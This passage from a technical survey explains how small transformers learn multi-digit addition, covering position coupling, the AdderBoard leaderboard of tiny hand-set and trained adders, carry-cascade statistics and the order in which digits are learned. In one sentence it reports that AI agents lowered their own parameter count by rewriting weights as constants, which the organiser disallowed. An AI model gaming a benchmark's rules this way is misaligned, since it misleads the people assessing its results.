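Several failures on unfamiliar lengths seem to come from this step rather than from carrying. Lee and colleagues trained a network on reversed sums with one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it could not add two-digit numbers. They trained another network on detailed working for up to three digits and gave it the sum 8465 + 3541. When it listed the digits, it left one out of each number, and it then added 846 and 351 correctly. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, report that standard transformers struggled with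 long addition even with reversed numbers and several million examples. They suspected that lining up the digits was harder for the networks than adding them. The problem isn't confined to transformers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of the sequence model Mamba, reports perfect accuracy on reversed five-digit sums but little or no success on longer ones.

One remedy, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues call index hints, is to write a letter before each digit to mark its column. With a leading zero added to each addend, 555 + 448 becomes a0b5c5d5 + a0b4c4d8 = a1b0c0d3. This doubles the length of the sequence, and the network has to produce the letters as well as the digits.

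Cho and colleagues put the label into the position encoding instead, so the sequence doesn't get longer. Their scheme, called position coupling, gives digits with the same place value the same position number, whereas normally each token gets its own. For 555 + 448 = 3001, where the answer 1003 is written in reverse, the units digits of all three numbers might get 8, the tens digits 7, the hundreds digits 6, and the thousands digit of the answer 5. During training the numbering starts at a random point, so that the network also learns the labels it will need for longer sums.

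With these labels, one-layer networks with four heads trained on sums of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers with a median exact-match accuracy above 95 per cent. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 digits was enough for 135-digit sums. Six-layer networks given index hints got no further than 50 digits. A shallow network needs some position information. Cho and colleagues prove that, without any, a one-layer decoder gives the same first answer digit whatever the order of the tokens before the equals sign. They calculate that it could get at most 6.2 per cent of three-digit sums right.

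Cho and colleagues also varied the format while keeping the place-value labels, which tests reversal more cleanly than a comparison with an unaided baseline. One-layer networks added numbers longer than those they had trained on almost perfectly if the numbers were padded and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. Without any reversal, their accuracy fell slightly even on the lengths they had trained on. Six-layer networks with eight heads did better than one-layer networks when the sums lacked padding or reversal. The derivation would lead one to expect this, because reversal removes work that a network would otherwise need more layers to do. The larger networks did slightly worse when the sums had both, and Cho and colleagues suggest that they may have learned shortcuts that work only for familiar lengths.

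The attention patterns of a smaller network closely match the inequality. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer network with two heads on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. When the network predicts s_i, one head attends to a_i and b_i. The other attends to a_(i-1), b_(i-1) and s_(i-1), the three digits needed to work out the carry, as in an adder whose weights they set by hand. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds a similar but fainter pattern for reversed sums of up to four digits, where the network attends mainly to the matching digits and less to the preceding ones. Neither pattern shows what the heads copy. To confirm that a network works out the carry this way, one would have to change s_(i-1) and check that the next digit changes as the rule predicts. The wrong-digit test of Lee and colleagues comes closest to this, but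 they ran it on a different network.

McLeish and colleagues independently developed nearly the same labels, which they call Abacus embeddings. They write all the numbers in reverse and count digits from the start of each one, so the units digit always comes first and the numbers need no padding. They trained 16-layer networks on numbers of up to 20 digits, and the best reached 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums. Part of this accuracy came from feeding the input back in at each layer and reusing layers. On sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, these changes raised average accuracy from 92.9 per cent for a standard network with the same labels to 99.1 per cent.

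A follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025), combined place-value labels with written-out working to add many numbers. The network writes a running total after each number, in reverse, so it only ever has to add two numbers at a time. Each token has two labels, one for its column and one for which number it belongs to. Two-layer networks with two heads, trained on 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each, reached a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Without the working, networks with place-value labels failed almost completely beyond the sizes in training. With working, most heads attended to a fixed, small number of earlier tokens at each step, whereas in a network without working or place-value labels, one head attended to the matching digits of all eleven numbers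 at once.

Padding helped in this setting but was not essential. When Cho and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell moderately but stayed reasonable for numbers shorter than 25 digits.

These results show that a small network can add long numbers by something very like the school method, but the researchers supplied much of that method through the format. The labels mark which digits form a column, and the reversed answer lets the network work through the columns in the order a person would. A plain-format network without place-value labels has to find the columns and resolve cascades of carries internally, so a match with the school method would owe less to the format.

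### Which algorithm each format favours

| Format | What it lets the network avoid | Algorithm it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | Extracting digits from larger tokens | Any method that works by columns |
| Zero-padding | Working out the answer's length before writing its first digit | Any method that works by columns, especially at a fixed width |
| Plain answer | No part of the carrying, until the first digit above a cascade is there | Lookahead: left to right, in a tree or all at once |
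| Reversed answer | Resolving cascades internally | The school method, one column per token |
| Extra constant token before the answer, one layer | Nothing | The same algorithm as without it |
| Separators between digits (tested on multiplication) | Possibly, holding one digit and predicting the next at the same position | Carries computed internally, near the digit that needs them |
| Written-out working | Keeping carries or running totals in internal vectors | The steps in the working, if the network uses them |
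| Place-value labels | Finding which digits belong to the same column | Column methods that extend to longer numbers; with reversed answers, the school method |

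## Checking that a network could run the method

A format can favour the school method, but the network must also be able to carry it out. A researcher can check this without training by setting the weights by hand to implement the method. If the resulting network adds correctly, its architecture can run the algorithm. This doesn't show that training would produce those weights.

Hand-set weights can copy the school method closely. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape. The transformer updates its position on the tape with a binary ripple-carry adder. Each full adder uses several layers, so longer numbers need a deeper network. Most of the trained addition models have only one to three layers, so a hand-set adder is more informative about them if it is just as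 shallow.

### The AdderBoard challenge

In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train as small a transformer as they could to add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the task to everyone through AdderBoard, a leaderboard that ranks networks by parameter count.

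An entry must contain at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The code that runs the network must be generic, so that code can't pair up the digits or pass a carry from one step to the next. Entrants can choose the format, including reversed digits. Trained and hand-coded networks have separate rankings. Papailiopoulos describes hand-coded weights as a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights.

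The smallest networks on the leaderboard have 62 parameters (trained) and 10 (hand-coded), but two later reports describe smaller ones. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), whose second author is Anthropic's AI model, reports a trained network with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) reports a hand-coded network with five, which Ganesan submitted to the leaderboard. Ganesan gives the previous record as six parameters, which was disputed, or ten under strict counting.

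| Parameters | Weights | Accuracy | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Trained | 100% | Two layers, from Claude Code |
| 1,644 | Trained | 99.04% | One layer, with each pair of digits as a single token, from Codex |
| 62 | Trained | 100% | One layer, first on the trained list |
| 57 | Trained | 100% | One layer, MicroAdder |
| 36 | Set by hand | 100% | Two layers, digits weighted by powers of ten |
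| 10 | Set by hand | 100% | One layer, first on the hand-coded list |
| 5 | Set by hand | 100% | One layer, carry read from the previous answer digit |

The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, which include the longest carry chains. A network can meet the 99 per cent threshold even if it can't pass a carry through more than two columns that sum to 9, because it would still get about 99.7 per cent of random ten-digit sums right. A perfect score is better evidence, mostly because of the edge cases. A network that fails only when a carry must pass through five or more such columns would make an average of just 0.2 errors on the 10,000 random sums.

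The totals depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a value once even if the network uses it in several places, and leaves out fixed sinusoidal position encodings. A similar competition, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen weights and most stored constants. *TinyAdder*, the code for the 36-parameter entry, comes in versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters, and its author admits that the smallest is "pushing the rules". Ganesan's AI agents later reduced their own count to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the program, but Ganesan disallowed this. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how much information an adder needs. The designs are more useful, because anyone can see from them how the networks carry.

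### A hand-set adder that carries

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the five-parameter network from the rules in a single eight-minute run. The network got all 10,010 test sums right on each of three sets of random sums, and none right when its weights were randomised.

The network has one layer with two attention heads. Its input is the first number, a 0, the second number and another 0, with each number written units first. The network then appends the answer one digit at a time, also units first. Digits with the same place value are therefore 11 positions apart. The position encoding repeats every 11 positions, so it labels each column in much the same way as the position coupling of Cho and colleagues.

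When the network is about to write s_i, one head attends to a_i and b_i and averages them. A gain of 2 turns this average back into their sum. The other head attends to the column to the right, including the answer digit the network has just written there, and produces

(a_(i-1) + b_(i-1) - s_(i-1)) / 3

This is the subtraction that Cho and colleagues use to recover a carry, but divided by 3 because of the averaging over three positions. The result is 3 or 3.33 if a carry is due, and 0 or -0.33 if not.

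Ganesan's description leaves out how the network would subtract s_(i-1), which an ordinary average would add. The method needs the minus sign because, with a plus sign, a column with 5 + 5, which writes 0 and carries, would give the same value as one with 5 + 0, which writes 5 and doesn't carry.

Next, a sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) converts the result into a carry. Its threshold is 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3, and the step is so steep that the output is practically always 0 or 1.

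To choose the answer digit, the network treats numbers as angles, with 36 degrees for each unit, so that ten units make a full circle. The score for each candidate digit k is

cos(36° × (a_i + b_i + c_i - k))

This is highest when k is the last digit of the column's total. A total of 13 has the same angle as 3, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract ten.

In the hundreds column of 555 + 448, for example, the first head computes 5 + 4 = 9. The second computes (5 + 4 - 0) / 3 = 3, where the 0 is the digit the network wrote in the tens column. Because 3 is above 1.5, the carry is 1, so the total is 9 + 1 = 10 and the network writes 0. The units column has no column to its right, so the second head reads the two separating zeros instead and gives no carry. After the last column, the first head reads the same zeros as its digit pair. They add nothing, so the final carry becomes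 the leading digit.

This network has an explicit carry variable, because its sigmoid outputs the resolved carry c_i. If a researcher forced c_i to 0 in the hundreds column of 555 + 448, the network would write 9 there. In the thousands column it would then compute 9 - 9 = 0 and get no carry, so the answer would be 0903, as expected when a carry ripples.

The five-parameter transformer recalculates the carry each time from the digit it has written, rather than storing the carry between columns. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a recurrent network could do the task with fewer than ten parameters, using one neuron for the current digit and another for the carry. The transformer uses the written digit in place of that second neuron.

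The design is limited evidence about ordinary transformers because its architecture includes features chosen with addition in mind: the 11-position cycle, the carry gate and the cosine scores. The ten-parameter entry is closer to a standard model. Its single layer derives from Qwen, a family of language models, and has one attention head and a small MLP.

### Adding by powers of ten

The 36-parameter entry uses a different algorithm. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by the entry's author, explains that reversing the digits would make carrying easy but seemed "less clean". The numbers therefore keep their usual digit order, padded with zeros, and the network has to get the leading digit right first.

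The first layer assigns a power of ten to each position using ALiBi, a scheme that weakens attention with distance, here by a factor of ten per token. The powers decrease along each number and start again after the plus and equals signs. The network multiplies each digit by its power, so the first 5 in 555 counts as 500. In the second layer, a head averages these values over all the tokens so far, counting the answer digits as negative. After the network adjusts for the number of tokens, this average gives the part of the sum it has yet to write.

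To pick the next digit, the network compares this remainder with (k + 0.5) times the current power of ten for each digit k, and chooses the digit with the closest value. For 555 + 448, the remainder at the equals sign is 1003. The digits 0 and 1 correspond to 500 and 1500, and 1003 is slightly closer to 1500, so the network writes 1. The remainder is now 3, which gives 0 in both the hundreds and the tens. The units need different rounding, because 3 is equally far from 2.5 and 3.5.

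The network adds 555 and 448 as whole quantities. No part of it computes a carry, and any carrying happens inside the computer's own arithmetic. The running total and the input digits determine c_2, so a sufficiently flexible probe might detect a carry that the network never uses. Papailiopoulos lists per-digit arithmetic and carry propagation among the things addition requires, but this entry does neither as a separate step.

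A rippling adder and an algorithm that keeps a running total can be hard to tell apart by their answers. Changing c_2 from 1 to 0 in the rippling adder lowers the answer from 1003 to 903, and so does subtracting 100 from the running total. A better test is to copy in the activation from a sum with the same carry but different digits. If the activation holds only the carry, the answer should not change. If it holds the running total, the network should write the digit that fits the other sum.

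Failing on long cascades doesn't prove that a network carries, either. A network that keeps a running total with too little precision can't distinguish 9999 from 10001, so it would also fail on cascades. But it would fail on sums without a cascade too, such as 5000 + 5001, where no column sums to 9. The 36-parameter network avoids these errors by using double precision, because its running total needs at least 11 decimal digits and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven.

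The author doubts that training could find this solution. Its scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in double precision. But the author thinks a network might learn something analogous, so we can't rule out a running total in a trained network without checking.

### What MicroAdder learned

MicroAdder is a good test case because its 57 parameters are all trained from random starting values, yet it is nearly as small as some of the hand-set adders. It has one layer, with one attention head and an MLP with two hidden units. Both numbers and the answer start with the units digit. Zarechnev and Claude trained it on a mix of sums that included many long carries, and it got all 10,010 test sums right.

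The residual stream has only five dimensions, two for the digit and three for its position. The ten digits lie evenly spaced on an arc of about 69 degrees. The attention weights depend only on position, so the head attends to the same positions in every sum. It can't search for the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9, the way a head with content-dependent attention could.

Zarechnev and Claude compare the trained network's size with that of hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 parameters, and attribute the ratio of 1.43 to having to find the solution by training. The comparison is now out of date, since hand-set networks now need only ten or five parameters. The networks compared may also use different algorithms, because the 36-parameter entry on the leaderboard adds by powers of ten.

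They explain the network's architecture more clearly than how it carries. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about an earlier version, gives the simplest description of the carrying. The head averages the two digits of a column. Larger digits sit higher on the arc, so the height of the average reflects the digits' sum. The two MLP units then detect whether the sum is at least 10.

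If the network only checked whether the column to the right sums to 10 or more, it would get about 65 per cent of random ten-digit sums right. MicroAdder got every test sum right, so it must also have some way to pass a carry through columns that sum to 9.

The write-up's introduction claims that a one-layer network can't chain carries through its earlier outputs because it hasn't generated those digits yet, so it must look ahead at the input digits instead. A later section, however, describes "autoregressive carry propagation", which means carrying through the generated digits.

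The reason given in the introduction is wrong for the units-first format, though it would hold for the plain format. When a units-first network predicts s_i, it has already written s_(i-1), and that digit is the token at the position where it makes the prediction. MicroAdder therefore has the digit in its residual stream before the head fetches anything.

The two explanations, carrying through generated digits and lookahead, might apply to different versions of the network. Zarechnev and Claude link carrying through generated digits to forcing the network to reuse weights, and in the 57-parameter version one matrix does three jobs. They report that this constraint led to a "qualitatively different solution" from the 67-parameter network's. The lookahead account could therefore be left over from an earlier version, though even that version wrote its answers with the units first.

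The architecture makes carrying through the output more plausible than resolving every cascade from the input digits alone. Resolving them from the inputs would probably require a head with fixed attention to have weights that shrink about tenfold with each column, as in the powers-of-ten design. In a cascade through nine columns, the digits that decide the carry would contribute about a billionth as much as those at the top, too little for 32-bit arithmetic to capture reliably. Reading the carry from the written digit avoids this problem.

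One experiment could show whether MicroAdder reads the carry from the digit it has just written or looks ahead at the inputs. One could give it 555 + 448, let it write 3 in the units, then replace the 0 it writes in the tens with a 9. If it reads the written digit, it should find 5 + 4 - 9 = 0, meaning no carry, and write 9 in the hundreds. If it looks ahead, it should still write 0. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger network, and its accuracy fell only partly, so MicroAdder might also use both sources. To check for lookahead directly, one could block the head from attending to input digits more than one column to the right. This should cause errors on long cascades only if the network relies on those digits.

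The write-up reports neither experiment. Zarechnev, who publishes the code under the name evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper". The trained weights of the 57- and 67-parameter versions are public, so anyone could run the experiments on each to see whether the mechanism changed.

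## Long carries in the data and the order in which digits are learned

Zarechnev and Claude trained MicroAdder on a mix of sums with many long carries. Random sums contain very few, so training on them gives a network few examples to learn from, and a test on random sums is a poor measure of how well it handles long carries.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less, 10 to 9, and 45 to 10 or more. For a carry to start in the units and cross all of a five-digit sum, the units must sum to 10 or more and the other four columns to exactly 9. The probability of this is

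0.45 × 0.1^4 = 0.000045

or 45 in a million. Every further column makes it ten times smaller. In ten-digit numbers, a carry crosses the whole sum about once in 2.2 billion.

Shorter cascades are more common, partly because they can start in several places. The length of a cascade here is the number of columns summing to 9 that it passes through. A random n-digit sum contains on average (n - k) × 0.45 × 0.1^k cascades of length k or more. The table sorts random five-digit sums by their longest cascade.

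| Longest cascade | Example | Share of random sums | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12345 + 11116 | 82.6% | 8,261 |
| 1 | 00045 + 00055 | 16.0% | 1,604 |
| 2 | 00445 + 00555 | 1.26% | 126 |
| 3 | 04445 + 05555 | 0.086% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 44445 + 55555 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |

A network that fails on every cascade longer than two columns would still get 99.91 per cent of these sums right. If it failed only on the longest cascades, 64 per cent of random test sets of 10,000 sums would contain none that it gets wrong.

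### Scoring by cascade length

Quirke and colleagues tested a one-layer network on a million five-digit sums, and it got 12,621 wrong. A million random sums would include about 13,500 with a cascade of two or more columns, so the error count is about what we would expect if the network failed on nearly all of these and on little else. The match also suggests that the test questions were mostly random.

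If the test sums were drawn at random, a perfect score on longer numbers is weaker evidence that a network can handle long carries. A two-layer network made no errors on a million ten-digit sums, but only about two in a million random ten-digit sums have a cascade of six or more columns. The researchers report that their networks also solve individual cases such as 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry crosses eight columns. Their 14-digit network made 199 errors in a million. Only about 40 in a million random sums of that length would have a cascade of five or more columns, so this network must also get some sums with shorter cascades wrong.

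A network could do well on random sums of any length by using only a few columns for each answer digit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that a network trained on n-digit sums can extend to longer ones if its position encoding depends on relative distance. It would work out each answer digit from that column and the n - 1 columns to its right, and could get the digit wrong only if each of those n - 1 columns sums to 9. For n = 5, this happens once in 10,000 digits. The network would get at least 99.8 per cent of random 20-digit sums right, even though it could not resolve a long cascade of carries.

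A better test uses a separate set of sums for each cascade length k:

1. Draw one column from the 45 pairs that sum to 10 or more.
2. Draw the next k columns from the ten pairs that sum to 9.
3. If there is a column above these, draw it from the other 90 pairs, so that the cascade stops there.
4. Fill the remaining columns at random, and discard the sum if it contains a longer cascade elsewhere.

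The researcher then reports exact-match accuracy for each k. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 sums of one length, its failure rate at that length is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

The test also needs sums like 555 + 444, where neighboring columns each add to 9 but no carry enters them, alongside sums like 555 + 448, where one does. Otherwise a network could get every answer right by always adding a carry to a run of 9s.

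Zhao and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers below 1000, with the digits of the answer reversed, and tested it on two sets of sums. It got 99.99 per cent right on three-digit sums in which every column sends out a carry, and 98.03 per cent right on sums whose answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1000, such as 890 + 109 = 999. A network that always carries out of a column whose digits sum to 9 would make no mistakes on the first set. In the second, the hundreds digits nearly always sum to 9, sometimes with a carry coming in and sometimes without. The lower score may mean that the network sometimes confused the two cases, but the researchers don't break down the errors this way.

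### Putting long carries into the training data

Quirke and colleagues trained each network on 1 to 4 million examples. If these had all been random five-digit sums, a carry would have crossed the whole sum in only 45 to 180 of them. The same number of random ten-digit sums would almost certainly have contained no such case.

They therefore enriched 60 per cent of the training data and left the rest random. For addition, they picked one of the two numbers at random and changed some of its digits so that those columns summed to 9. If each column has an even chance of being changed, a carry crosses an entire five-digit sum in about 1.2 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.0045 per cent without enrichment.

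Most of the resulting two-layer addition networks made fewer than ten errors in a million. With one layer, more cascades in the data made training faster but didn't lower the final loss, so the one-layer network's failures weren't simply due to a lack of examples. Adding attention heads to that layer didn't help either, nor did adding a second layer with only two heads per layer. The smallest network that substantially lowered the loss had two layers with three heads each. We can't tell from this comparison how well the two-layer networks would have done on random data alone.

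Zarechnev and Claude report a larger effect from changing the data. In an earlier version of MicroAdder with 75 parameters, only about one in ten random seeds produced a network that could add. They then raised the carry mix, which sets how much of the training data is carry-heavy sums, from 0.3 to 0.8, and all three seeds they tried with a 74-parameter version succeeded. If the success rate had still been one in ten, the chance of three successes in a row would have been one in a thousand.

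The higher mix may not fully explain the improvement, because the schedule for phasing out the extra carries also changed. At first, the program removed them once the network got more than 90 per cent of tokens right. Accuracy then dropped, the program put the carries back, and the cycle repeated. The new schedule reduced them gradually at fixed training steps, regardless of accuracy.

If long cascades are missing from the data, a rule that handles only short ones has practically the same loss as the exact rule, so training does little to favor the exact one. The need for enrichment therefore doesn't necessarily count against the school method, even though a person who knows how to carry doesn't need separate practice with carries of every length. One way to find out whether a network has learned a general rule would be to leave cascades of one length out of the training data and test on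 those.

### What the training curves show

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, plotted the loss during training of a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers in plain format. The total loss fell in a series of small bumps, and the loss on each of the six answer digits had its own sudden drop. With 15-digit numbers, there were 16 drops.

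They mainly studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They produced it in five-digit addition by training on just 700 sums with a penalty on large weights. With plenty of data, the sudden drops still occurred, but the network skipped the long period of memorising.

The separate drops suggest that the network doesn't learn one rule and apply it to every column at once, although the school method uses the same rule throughout. The order of the drops varied between runs, but those for the first two answer tokens, the highest digits in plain format, tended to come early.

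Quirke and Barez saw something similar in their one-layer network. The top digit, which is always 0 or 1, came well before the others. The units digit came later, but once the network had discovered how to compute it, its loss quickly became the lowest of all. (Within the middle columns, the network got better at base sums before it got better at using carries.)

The top digit is also the first one the network learns when answers are reversed, even though the network writes it last. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* describes a small transformer trained to add two numbers of up to four digits in this format. The loss hardly moved for a long stretch of training and then fell abruptly. During the plateau, the network already predicted the final carry correctly but still failed on the rest of the answer.

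The final carry is much easier to predict than the other digits because it has only two possible values and the highest column alone determines it in 90 per cent of sums. A network that guesses in the remaining cases can get about 95 per cent right without using any other column. Getting the top digit mostly right is therefore no evidence that a network can resolve cascades.

The researchers attribute the plateau to attention heads being slow to learn where to attend. They tested this on a different task, in which the network adds neighbouring items in a list. Strengthening attention to the relevant items tenfold shortened the plateau. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors for each token and position) at their final values and retrained the rest, the plateau disappeared. Doing the same with the MLP made little difference. They didn't report these interventions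 for addition. However, Kruthoff found that in one-layer networks that add three-digit numbers, accuracy jumped when the attention formed a staircase pattern, in which successive answer positions attend to successive digit pairs.

### Four numbers, highest digit first

To follow the order of learning in more detail, Zhao and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on a million examples of adding four numbers between 0 and 999, and measured how often it got each answer digit wrong. One example is 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, or 0471 in reversed format.

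In both formats, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. A person works them out in the opposite order. The network's order is especially surprising in reversed format, where it writes the units digit first and doesn't need a carry for it.

The order held up in most of the variations they tried:

- **Order of writing:** Two other arrangements of the answer digits gave the same result, as did reversing the digits of the input numbers.
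- **Size:** Networks with 12 and 14 layers learned in the same order, and so did Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the task.
- **Position encoding:** With two relative encodings, the network still learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in that order, but had not learned the units after more than 2 million steps.
- **Attention in both directions:** When each position could also attend to later ones in the text so far, the higher digits still improved first, but the units eventually overtook the tens.
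- **Written-out working:** When the network wrote out the total of each column before the answer, it learned the thousands first and the other three digits at nearly the same time.

Early in training, the predicted sums were often hundreds away from the correct ones. By about 60,000 steps, most were within 20. The errors formed a bell curve around zero that narrowed over time, as if the network were estimating the sums with increasing precision.

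### Why the top digit might come first

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another and is zero if the two are independent. They prove that it is zero between any single input digit and any answer digit below the thousands. Suppose one of the four numbers ends in 7. The other three units digits are random, so the total is still equally likely to end in any digit. By contrast, a large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit more likely.

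Input digits become useful for predicting the lower answer digits once the carry out of their column is known. With two numbers, for example, s_i is at least a_i if column i produces no carry, and at most a_i if it does. With four numbers, the carry can range from 0 to 3, but knowing it helps in the same way.

This suggests that learning one digit helps the network learn the next. The network learns the thousands digit first because it correlates directly with single input digits. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds, so the network can then use it to learn the hundreds digit, and it continues down through the lower digits in the same way. The researchers also measured the mutual information between the input digits and the network's predictions. Each sharp drop in the loss came as one of these measures reached its value in the training data. The timing fits their explanation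 but doesn't show how the network represents a carry.

They tested the chain by disrupting one answer digit during training. In some runs they replaced the digit with a random one. In others they kept the correct digit but removed it from the loss, so the network got no feedback on it.

| Format | Change during training | Effect on the lower digits |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Random thousands digit | The network learned none of them |
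| Reversed | No loss on the thousands digit | Errors stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing |
| Reversed | Random hundreds digit | Errors on the tens stayed above 20%, and the network didn't learn the units |
| Reversed | No loss on the hundreds digit | Errors on the tens and units stayed near 90% |
| Reversed | Random tens digit | The network still learned the units |
| Plain | Random thousands digit | The network learned none of them |
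| Plain | Random hundreds digit | The network learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long |

The reversed runs with a random thousands digit are the most informative. That digit comes last, so it can't affect the text from which the network predicts the units. The last digits of the four numbers still contain all the information needed for the units, yet the network failed to learn to predict the units in hundreds of thousands of steps. The runs without loss on the thousands digit rule out the simplest objection, that random targets made the training too noisy.

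The results don't fit a strict chain, though. If each digit depended on the one above it, a random tens digit should have stopped the network from learning the units, and in plain format a random hundreds digit should have done more than slow learning down. The top digit seems to matter most. It may get training started by giving the attention heads their first training signal to attend to the input digits. That would connect these results to the slow learning of attention in the plateau study, but the experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the one based on carries.

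### Operand count, format or depth?

In all of the studies, transformers learn the top digit first or tend to learn it early. The studies differ mainly on when the units digit is learned.

| Study | Numbers added | Format | Layers | Top digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Lieberum | 2 | Plain | 1 | Usually early | Position varied between runs |
| Quirke and Barez | 2 | Plain | 1 | First | Soon had the lowest loss |
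| *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* | 2 | Reversed | 1 or 2 | First | After the plateau |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 and 4 | Both | 6 | First | Last |

The answer format probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found that otherwise identical networks learned the digits in the same order whether the answers were plain or reversed.

The number of operands is a more plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because Zhao and colleagues' network still learned the digits from highest to lowest when they trained it on two numbers. Adding four numbers should make the units digit harder to learn, since it then depends on one of 10,000 combinations of digits, compared with one of 100 pairs for two numbers. In a batch of 512 sums, each pair appears about five times, while each combination of four appears about once in 20 batches.

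Their multiplication experiment suggests that the order in which digits are learned also depends on the task. When a network multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the product's digits from both ends at once, and learned the units digit early. The units digit depends on only two input digits, and either one alone gives some information about it. For example, if either is 0, the product ends in 0.

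Depth is the remaining possible explanation, since the units did well in one-layer networks and came last in six-layer ones. But a shallow network may only seem to learn the units first. It can't resolve long cascades, so its loss on the other digits can't fall to zero. The units need no carry, so they can end up with the lowest loss even if the network didn't learn them first. The studies also differ in network size, training settings and whether they measured loss or errors. Isolating depth would require training networks with one, two and six layers on the same two-number sums and recording when each digit first reaches a fixed accuracy.

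### From learning order to algorithm

The order in which a network learns the digits rules out some simple accounts of how it adds. If it predicts the top digit correctly while its units digit is still no better than a guess, it can't be working out the top digit from a finished units digit. It could still be using the school method, which needs only the carry from the units, because a network could learn to detect that carry well before it learns which digit to write.

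We can't infer the order in which a network computes the digits from the order in which it learned them. A network may learn the units last and still, once trained, compute them in its first layer. Nanda and Lieberum's networks learned the digits in different orders on different runs, but that doesn't necessarily mean they ended up with different algorithms.

Some of what a network learns early can remain after training. Quirke and colleagues describe a five-digit network that recomputes one carry instead of reusing a better value from earlier in the text, and relies on the earlier value only when the two disagree. They suggest that it learned a rough version of the carry first and a more complete one later. This is an interpretation of the trained network, since they didn't track the two parts during training.

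The shrinking errors in four-number addition are similarly ambiguous. They could come from a network that keeps a running total and gradually makes it more precise, as the hand-set adder with powers of ten does in a single pass, or from one that works by columns and learns the highest ones first. To tell these apart, one would have to save copies of the network at several points in training and swap activations between sums in each copy.

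## One-layer models and the sums they get wrong

Researchers have to examine a finished network's parts to find out which algorithm it uses, because training curves don't show this. Quirke and Barez did so for a decoder with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers in plain format, and presented their analysis in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The work began with the network in which Nanda and Lieberum had seen a separate drop in loss for each answer digit. In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Quirke proposed an internal structure that might explain why the order of the drops varied, and suggested tests for it.

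### The double staircase

The sum 54321+77779=132100 has 18 tokens, 12 for the question and six for the answer. From the equals sign onward, each of the three heads attends to the two digits of one column and moves one column to the right with each new token. When plotted, the attention weights form a staircase across each number, so Quirke and Barez call the pattern a double staircase. The heads are one step apart, so together they cover three neighboring columns. Networks trained on 10-digit and 15-digit sums showed the same pattern.

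When the network is about to write the digit in column i, the base head attends to column i, the near head to column i-1, and the far head to column i-2. (These names describe what each head attends to. Quirke and Barez number them.)

| Digit to write | Base head | Near head | Far head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | column 3 | column 2 | column 1 |
| Hundreds | column 2 | column 1 | column 0 |
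| Tens | column 1 | column 0 | not needed |
| Units | column 0 | not needed | not needed |

According to Quirke and Barez, the base head provides the base sum of its column. The near head provides whether its column sums to 10 or more, to 9, or to neither, and the far head provides only whether its column sums to 10 or more. The MLP then combines all three into an answer digit. In terms of the three-way carry states, the network adds a one to column i if

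T_(i-1) = 1, or T_(i-1) = U and T_(i-2) = 1

and otherwise adds nothing. We can call this the three-column rule. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode applies it to the five columns of input digits but leaves out the leading digit of the answer.

### What the ablations show

Quirke and Barez first ablated whole token positions. Ablating the equals sign or any of the first five answer digits raised the loss to between 0.32 and 1.18, while ablating the other positions left it at 0.07. They conclude that the network does all of the addition in six steps. They say it could have started on the carries earlier but may have learned not to because training favors compact algorithms.

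A simpler explanation is that a one-layer network cannot pass the result of a computation at one position to another. A carry computed before the end of the second number would therefore be useless, and ablating those earlier positions could not have changed the answer.

Ablating individual heads is more informative, because training determines what they do. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the near or the far head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Doing the same to the base head raised it to 3.7, which is worse than the loss of 2.3 from giving all ten digits equal probability. An appendix gives slightly different losses (4.7 for the base head, 0.016 and 0.062 for the others), but the conclusion is the same.

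This is good evidence for the base head's role, but sums without carries can't show what the other two heads do. Quirke and Barez got better evidence from the second one-layer network, whose answers start with a plus sign, by ablating each of its heads and recording which answer digits went wrong.

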